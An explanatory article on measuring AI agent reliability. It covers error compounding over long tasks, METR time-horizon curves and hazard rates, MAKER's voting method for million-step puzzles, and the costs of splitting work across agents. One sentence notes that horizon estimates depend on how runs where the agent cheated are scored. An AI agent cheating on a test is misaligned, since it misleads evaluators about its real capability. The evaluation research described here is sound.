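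More trials don't help if their conditions differ from those of real use. Suppose the wholesaler tests 3,000 invoices without an error, but only 30 of them are phone photographs. The upper limit on the error rate is 0.1% for that mix of invoices but about 10% for photographs. If suppliers start sending more photographs, the 99.9% reliability figure no longer applies. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) defines an agent's accuracy only for a stated distribution of queries. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) advises businesses to measure reliability on their own tasks, partly because agents in real use often need more steps than benchmarks require.

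*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of evidence that an agent can't complete a dangerous task can depend heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one example, the task has four stages and the agent fails ten out of ten tries at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 tries at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only ten tries. Both figures assume that the agent is never more successful in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

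### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Safety engineers work with much stricter targets. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also say that SIL 4, a demanding level in an industrial safety standard, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. The two figures can't be compared directly because the first is a rate per hour and the second, as they give it, is a probability with no unit of time.

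By the rule of three, proving the aviation target through flight alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 34 years with 10,000 aircraft constantly in the air. So engineers also rely on knowing how a system works and how it can fail. Rabanser and colleagues mention that flight-critical software must run deterministically, that aircraft sensors are tested in extreme temperatures and turbulence, and that engineers model thousands of possible failures in nuclear reactors.

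These targets are not directly comparable to an agent's 99% on a benchmark, so the gap does not mean that the agent is millions of times less safe. The safety targets count only catastrophic or dangerous failures, whereas a benchmark usually counts a misplaced comma the same as a payment to the wrong company. A flight hour is also a different unit from an invoice, and can contain thousands of decisions.

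The methods behind the targets don't transfer easily to language models either. Engineers can list the ways in which a valve or a sensor fails, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model that reads whatever suppliers send. Engineers can also install backups. If two devices each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in ten billion. Two copies of the same language model may misread the same smudged digit, so a second copy adds much less protection.

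The wholesaler can still set a separate target for severe errors, as safety engineers do, and meet it without a better model. If a clerk must confirm the account by phone before any payment above €10,000, a large payment goes to the wrong account only if both the agent and the clerk make a mistake. The agent can keep its ordinary error rate on small invoices.

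## Why does success fall as a task gets longer?

An agent that gets 99% of single entries right can still be poor at a job that requires many entries in a row. Suppose a supplier disputes what the wholesaler owes, and the agent has to rebuild the supplier's account from 200 invoices, credit notes and payments. Each entry builds on the previous balance, so one mistake makes the final balance wrong. With 99% accuracy per entry and independent errors, the agent gets the final balance right only about 13% of the time.

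### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. To find the number of steps an agent completes at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and solve for n:

- n × ln(p) = ln(s)
- n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
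|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so an agent can complete tasks about ten times as long at any given success rate. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the length of task an agent can complete half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a point.

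The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that nobody repairs a mistake. If the agent finds and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per entry rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of a correct final balance rises from 13% to 82%. The wholesaler could make these repairs easier by giving the agent the supplier's monthly statements, so it can compare balances along the way.

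Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR staff read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs and GPT-4 in eight, perhaps because the tasks o1 still failed were harder.

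### How METR measures a time horizon

Most jobs don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The shortest tasks in the original set, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

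The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tests, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

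GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes AI models' abilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

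A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The human times also come from people who are new to the project. On some of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, someone who knew the code would finish a 16-hour task in about one to three hours. The horizon can also change depending on how METR scores runs in which the agent cheated.

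Horizons may be shorter in ordinary work, where tasks are less tidy. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

### Does the risk of failing stay constant?

A time horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length. A buyer who needs 99% success has to know the shape of the rest of the curve, which depends on the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far.

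In his 2025 essay, Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for every minute of human working time. The chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon, as a radioactive material halves with each half-life:

- chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why a system that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one just by carrying on.

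Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model fit human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

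Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds a shape parameter, k:

- chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure per minute stays constant, as in Ord's model. The risk rises during the task if k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. When k is 0.6, an agent's risk per minute drops to about 40% of its earlier level by the time the agent is ten times as far into the task. For a person, it drops to about 23%.

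Better models had a lower risk throughout the task, but k did not clearly fall as models improved. If that pattern is real, models make fewer mistakes as they improve, but the way their risk declines during a task does not become more like people's. Hamilton is cautious about this pattern because the data for any single model are limited and the weakest models failed almost every task.

Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He gave little weight to the Weibull curve's better fit alone, because a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and so always fits at least as well as a constant hazard. He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

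Even so, a falling hazard across a whole set of tasks doesn't prove that the hazard falls within any one of them. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the hazard is constant within each group. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If all the tasks shared one constant hazard, a 73% success rate at one hour would imply 28% at four hours and less than 1% at 16. The hazard seems to fall with length only because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy group. Ord raised this possibility in 2025.

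METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure per minute were the same on every task, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. So much of the failure at a given length depends on which task the agent gets.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

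METR's own curve is a third candidate. Statisticians call it log-logistic. All three can have the same 50% horizon and still differ greatly at higher success rates. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, they predict the following:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic (β = 0.6) | 3.2 hours | 5 minutes | 23% |
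| Weibull (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 20% |

A business that needs 99% success could therefore give the agent tasks of up to 14 minutes under one assumption, but less than a minute under another. The two curves with a falling hazard predict lower success rates on short tasks and higher ones on very long tasks.

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes is closest to the log-logistic prediction, but this is hardly evidence for that curve, because METR reads the figure off a log-logistic curve. When Hamilton compared the fits directly, the Weibull was better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. An analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the log-logistic. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information is.

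The two models can differ by more than they do in the table, which uses typical values of β and k. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the log-logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

More data could settle the matter, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent ones. METR has a couple of hundred. METR explains that the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

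Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in the range that matters here. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them about two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

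The constant-hazard estimate of 14 minutes and the log-logistic estimate of five minutes both lie in this flat stretch. If an agent's success rate is nearly the same at two minutes as at 30, a tiny improvement could move its 99% horizon from two minutes to 30. The wholesaler would learn more from testing the agent on its own five-minute jobs than from any of the three curves.

### Why models fail at long runs of easy steps

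The curves show how success declines, but not why. Puzzles are useful for investigating the cause because a tester can make them longer without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Adding a disk makes the solution about twice as long but requires no new understanding, because the same short rule generates every move.

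*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used puzzles like this to test thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models eventually failed as the puzzles grew longer, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion. Sinha and colleagues object that the models had followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong. They attribute the failures to mistakes in carrying out the plan rather than in choosing it.

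Compounding errors alone can make the success rate fall sharply as a task gets longer. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, it solves the puzzle with eight disks (255 moves) in 77% of attempts, with ten disks (1,023 moves) in 36%, and with 12 disks (4,095 moves) in 2%. A chart of these results by number of disks looks like a sudden loss of ability, although accuracy per move stays the same.

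Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan made a related criticism in a published comment on the Apple paper. They call the collapse an "agentic gap" rather than a "reasoning cliff". A model that can run code could write a short program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. The length of the answer may also be a problem. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. But an output limit can't explain a failure on a puzzle whose solution would have fit within it.

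These objections weaken the argument that the models failed because they can't reason, but they don't show that the models reason well. Someone could reply that reasoning includes carrying out a known rule dependably, and that a person who understood the rule would notice an illegal move. As with the letter puzzles that models solve with code, the answer depends on what we count as part of the ability. A system called MAKER has since solved the Tower of Hanoi by splitting it into small pieces, so the puzzle's length didn't make it impossible to solve.

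### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the tester names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The wholesaler's supplier account works the same way, with a balance in place of the total.

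All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% would have given it an 86% chance. Its accuracy must therefore have fallen on later turns, even though each turn required the same work.

The decline could have come from the growing amount of text the model had to read or from the mistakes in that text. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that had a chosen error rate. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting the turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

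With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the amount of text did matter. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), stayed almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

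Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because its history contains no errors until then. So the loss of accuracy in long texts matters more when any mistake ruins the job, as in the supplier's account without checks. Self-conditioning matters when the agent could still recover, because one mistake makes the next more likely while the agent needs to repair the first. Telling the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier answers from the text reduced it.

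In the same test, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. These thinking models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers, which could explain the result. Reinforcement learning may also have made them focus on getting the task right rather than on continuing the text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one family of thinking models and one repetitive task.

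Reasoning in writing also let models do more additions in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, the lengths that the leading models of 2025 could reach at an 80% success rate varied widely. The last column shows the accuracy per step that would produce each length if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
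|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a difference of less than 0.2 points per step.

Newer models can do much more even without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human time. Astra did especially well on tasks that require several steps in sequence. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and they differ from both METR's tasks and the running sum. Still, the limit of six additions clearly applied to the models of 2025, not to language models in general.

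### How much does length matter in ordinary work?

Real jobs mix different kinds of steps. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten freely downloadable ("open-weight") models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks into four groups by the estimated time a human would need, and ran each model three times per task in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the results for the simpler scaffold. The first results column shows the average share of runs that succeeded completely. The others give partial credit for finished subtasks, with 1 as the best score.

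| Human time | Complete success | Programming | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Programming scores fell by half, while document scores barely changed. The document tasks included extracting information from reports and combining several files into one. Some that took a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks that took a person just as long. A person has to read every page, but a model can take in a whole file at once, so human time greatly overstates how many chances the agent has to go wrong on these document tasks.

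Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, which would mean that one error makes others more likely. Their evidence is weak because it depends on how much longer they assume the long tasks are. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, which they assume are about four times as long. If errors were independent, the model would succeed on 33% of tasks four times as long, well above the observed rate. But a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as a five-minute one, and at six times the length the expected rate is only 19%.

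Over the full range, success fell much more slowly than a constant risk per minute predicts. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of tasks of up to five minutes. A two-hour task is at least 24 times as long, so a constant risk would leave a success rate of 17% or less, but the actual rate was 79.8%. This agrees with Hamilton's falling hazard and has the same possible explanations.

Many of the failures on long tasks also came too early for accumulated errors to be the cause. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it completed the first subtask 1% of the time on the shortest tasks and 25% of the time on the longest. It failed about 33% of the longest tasks, so if both figures cover the same runs, about three quarters of those failures came before it finished the first subtask. Those tasks were probably harder to start, or the model gave up on them. The study also stopped runs that reached a fixed number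 of steps or 120,000 input tokens, which affects long tasks more than short ones.

The second scaffold gave the agent a notepad whose contents it saw on every turn. On long tasks, the notepad lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. Writing and rereading notes used up steps and space, so a memory aid meant to help with long tasks can make them longer. The study didn't include the leading closed models, which may use such a notepad better.

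### When length itself is the difficulty

Length makes a task harder when later steps depend on earlier ones and mistakes go uncorrected. The supplier's account is such a task, but the wholesaler's monthly intake of 1,000 separate invoices isn't, because a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. METR likewise counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what came before can understand.

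Length can also prevent a model from learning a task. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes experiments in which the rules for each decision stayed the same and only the number of actions grew. Training became unstable because longer tasks gave the model more ways to go wrong and made it harder to tell which actions had led to success or failure. Combining several actions into one or setting subgoals made training more stable. Models trained on short versions could often do longer ones without further training, so the longer versions can't have required a wholly different skill.

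Many other long tasks are hard because they contain harder work. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Better accuracy on routine steps wouldn't help an agent that starts with a poor design. If the time humans take on a benchmark's tasks predicts AI success too weakly, METR regards a time horizon as meaningless and leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis.

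The wholesaler can find out which problem it has by changing only the length. It could test the agent on stretches of 50, 100 and 200 entries from accounts with similar entries. If the agent succeeds on 90% of the stretches of 50, and the risk of failure per entry is constant, it should succeed on about 81% at 100 and 66% at 200. A much lower success rate at 200 would suggest that the agent becomes less accurate as it has more text to process. If the rate is much higher than 66%, the agent may be repairing its mistakes, or the failures may come from a few difficult accounts, which would fail again on a second run.

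It should also record where the first mistake occurs. If the agent usually goes wrong at the first credit note in a foreign currency, whether that is entry 5 or entry 150, it needs help with foreign currencies, and shorter accounts would only make the problem appear less often.

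## When does splitting a task into pieces make it solvable?

The wholesaler's agent gets 99% of single entries right, but it completes a 200-entry supplier account without a mistake only about 13% of the time. The wholesaler could divide the account into 20 batches of ten entries and give each one to a fresh agent. Researchers call this decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks, solving them separately and combining the results.

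Splitting alone doesn't stop errors from compounding. Each of the 20 batches has about a 90% chance of being right, so the chance that all of them are right is still 13%. Splitting helps because each agent has less text to read, which raises its accuracy if long texts were lowering it. It also lets the wholesaler check each batch before the next one builds on it.

Checking small pieces works much better than checking the whole. Suppose comparing the work with the supplier's statements catches every mistake, and the agent can redo each faulty part once. If the wholesaler checks only the final balance, the chance of success rises from 13% to 25%, and the agent redoes 173 entries on average. If it checks every batch, the chance rises to 83%, and the agent redoes about 19.

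Splitting a task can also lose information each time one agent hands work to the next. The wholesaler therefore has to judge whether the benefit of shorter texts and better checks outweighs this loss.

### A million moves, one at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to split a task into the smallest possible pieces. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with more.

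MAKER works in three steps:

- It makes one move per call to the model. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a two-line method. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model writes down the next move and the position that results.
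- It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. The next call starts from the winning position and contains none of the earlier reasoning.
- It discards suspect answers before counting votes. An answer is suspect if it runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example because a disk is missing from the position.

Long answers are suspect because they usually mean the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for shorter answers and about one in ten beyond roughly 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model treated a buried disk as free to move. It then found three possible moves where the method allows only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Discarding such an answer wastes little work, because it covers only one move.

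### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same. Then:

- chance that the right answer wins the vote = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula comes from pairing each possible sequence of votes with the one in which every vote is swapped. If k is 3, the right answer might win by five votes to two, and in the swapped sequence the wrong answer wins by five to two. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second, because it has three more right votes and three fewer wrong ones. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so for any k the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to one.

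At 99% accuracy, a lead of three votes gives odds of about 970,000 to one that the winning answer is right. That is not quite enough for a puzzle with 1,048,575 moves, all of which must be right. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the vote's success rate raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Lead required (k) | Whole puzzle, 99% accuracy per answer | Whole puzzle, 99.9% accuracy per answer |
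|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task to be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The number of votes per move therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Requiring a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, or 4.3 million for the whole puzzle.

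Voting costs this little only when the pieces are small. If each agent made 1,000 moves, two agents' votes would match only if they agreed on all 1,000, which would rarely happen. Meyerson and colleagues derive a cost formula under which, at 99% accuracy per move, assigning 100 moves to each agent would roughly double the cost of a 95% chance of success, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

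### What MAKER achieved, and what it needed

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves, then calculated which would finish the puzzle most cheaply. Relatively small models without a reasoning mode made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Error rates changed little as the number of disks grew, which is expected if each call processes only a short text. The team chose GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and a lead of three.

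MAKER made every move correctly, but one run by itself shows only that the rate of error-free runs is probably above 5%. The voting records are better evidence because they cover a million separate decisions. After the first three votes, the number of undecided moves shrank at the steady rate the theory predicts.

The method requires someone to define the steps in advance, and here the researchers also supplied the strategy for choosing each move. The right answer has to be the most likely one at every step, and the attempts must not share too many errors. Each agent must pass on everything the next one needs, which is easy here because the position of 20 disks fits in a few lines.

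A few lines of code can also solve the Tower of Hanoi, without errors and almost for free. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say their aim was to find out whether a system built on language models can carry out a very long series of steps, not to solve the puzzle. They answer the complaint that real jobs tolerate a few errors by saying that some safety-critical jobs don't, and that a zero-error target exposes faults researchers might otherwise overlook.

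The reply justifies using the puzzle as a test, but the objection still limits what the result proves. The two-line method in the prompt is almost a program, and a programmer could automate most tasks with such exact rules. MAKER would be more useful for steps that require reading or judgement, such as working out which invoice a vague credit note refers to. The experiment doesn't show that the right answer is the most likely one at every such step.

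### When attempts share their errors

Voting can also help with tasks that haven't been split. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that a majority vote among five attempts cuts a 5% error rate to just over 0.1%. They work for Lyzr, a company whose agent design relies on such votes. They assume that the attempts fail independently, that each is wrong less than half the time, and that wrong attempts don't all settle on the same wrong answer.

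If the wrong answer is the most likely one, voting makes errors more likely. Suppose a smudge makes the wholesaler's agent read a 3 as an 8 on 60% of tries. Voting until one answer leads by three votes then picks the correct digit only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%.

Errors shared across attempts, called correlated errors, limit what voting can achieve even when the right answer is usually the most likely one. Suppose the agent has a 5% error rate, and on one invoice in five every attempt repeats the first one. Then on 1% of all invoices, every attempt gives the same wrong answer. Five votes reduce the error rate to 1.1%, and no number of votes can bring it below 1%.

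*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that the average correlation between attempts doesn't determine this limit. With a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12, the limit could be 0.7% if the errors follow the pattern in the invoice example, but as high as 3.1% under other patterns. The paper also compares voting with letting one agent think longer at the same total cost. With enough attempts, voting does better if its limit is below the error rate that remains however long a single agent thinks.

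MAKER's run would probably have failed if a wrong answer had been the likeliest on even one move, and it came close on move 10,241. Most moves needed only three votes, but this one needed 18. In two kinds of wrong answer, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The two kinds recorded the resulting position differently, so their votes were counted separately, and the right answer eventually won.

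Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that went wrong both times. With around one error per 1,000 moves, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could easily miss a few unusually difficult moves among a million. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors, which helped more than its small effect on the average error rate.

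Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between attempts, and Patel and colleagues use different models. If a digit is smudged, the wholesaler would do better to ask the supplier for a clean copy, because every vote depends on the same bad image.

### What a handoff costs

MAKER's agents could pass on the whole position, but an agent working on a long ledger usually has to pass on a summary. Anchan and Sen's model includes a tradeoff between two losses. The attention tax is the accuracy an agent loses as its text gets longer. The handoff tax is the accuracy lost because a new agent starts from a summary instead of the full record.

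In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The model gives each step a loss g:

- g = 0.002 + 0.000005 × number of tokens
- chance that the step succeeds = e^(−g)

When g is small, it nearly equals the chance of failure. A single agent's chance of failure is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the hundredth. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the total loss, or about a 2% chance of failure. If nobody repairs a mistake, the chance of completing the ledger is e^(−total loss).

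For 20 transactions, a single agent's losses add up to 0.56, which gives a 57% chance of success (e^(−0.56)). If four agents handle five transactions each, the first agent loses 0.065. The other three each lose 0.0725, which is more because they also have to read a summary, and another 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 0.3425, which gives a 71% chance of success.

| Transactions | One agent | Five transactions per agent | One transaction per agent |
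|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% (no split) | 88% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Splitting the shortest ledger into single transactions hurts performance, because the four handoffs hurt more than the shorter texts help. On the longest ledger, either split works better than a single agent, but giving each agent one transaction requires 99 handoffs, while the coarser split requires 19.

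For long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/a), where h is the handoff tax and a is the increase in g from one step to the next. Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. If the handoff tax were four times as large, the best number of steps would double.

These inputs are invented, but the model leads to two general conclusions. If an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its text grows, splitting the task can only do harm unless it also brings better checks. And a million-step task with a million handoffs can succeed only if each handoff loses almost nothing. With a loss of 0.02 per handoff, MAKER would have failed however well it voted on the moves. The wholesaler's agents should therefore pass on the exact balance and a list of open items rather than a loose description of the work so far.

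### The model tested on real agents

Anchan and Sen tested their model on computer-generated ledgers using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI, at a low reasoning setting. Some transactions made sense only with earlier information. A reversal, for example, listed an earlier payment's number but not its amount. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open items and the last twelve amounts. Both systems worked on the same 100 ledgers at each length.

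| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The split system did better than the single agent at every length, but it still failed on nine in ten of the longest ledgers. It used 0.2 million tokens on each of those, while the single agent used about 2 million because it reread its growing record at every step.

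To predict these results, Anchan and Sen measured how quickly a single agent's accuracy fell and how much a handoff lost. They left out percentage fees, because a correct calculation on a wrong balance still gives a wrong fee. For the other entries, they predicted that the split system would succeed on 61%, 27% and 7% of ledgers at the three lengths, and it succeeded on 69%, 24% and 11%.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a strict test of the model. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs were finished. Their estimate of the handoff tax was so imprecise that the true value could have been zero. They also predicted that splitting would start to help at ten transactions, but the shortest ledgers had 20, so the experiment didn't test whether splitting stops helping on shorter ones.

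Splitting may also help less with better models. The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% when it had fewer than 2,000 tokens to read to 71% when it had more than 36,000, perhaps partly because the text included its own earlier mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, length alone hardly reduced the largest models' accuracy. The better a model handles long texts, the longer a task has to be before splitting helps.

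Sometimes a simpler remedy may be enough. In another experiment, Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of answers without the required final line rose from zero to 25.5%. The instruction to write that line was at the top of the text. Anchan and Sen expect repeating it next to the question to help, but they didn't test this.

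### One agent or several?

Research on whether several agents do better than one seems to reach opposite conclusions. Anchan and Sen review two proofs in favour of the single agent. Tran and Kiela start from a theorem in information theory that processing a message can't add information to it. For example, a summary of a ledger can't contain more information about the ledger than the ledger itself. So if both systems may write the same amount of reasoning, an agent with the full record should do at least as well as agents that pass summaries to each other. Ao and colleagues prove a similar result for an ideal decision-maker that has all the information the separate agents have.

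These proofs assume that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it is given, which real models often don't. In Tran and Kiela's experiments with intact text, the single agent did better on questions that combine several facts. The advantage reversed when they badly corrupted the text the single agent had to read.

By contrast, Tang and colleagues prove that the relative advantage of several agents grows without limit as a task gets longer. But their agents each attempt every step independently instead of dividing the work, and whenever at least one answer is right, a selector picks a right one with a fixed probability. Anchan and Sen point out that this is a result about extra attempts, and that the proof doesn't count the resources they use.

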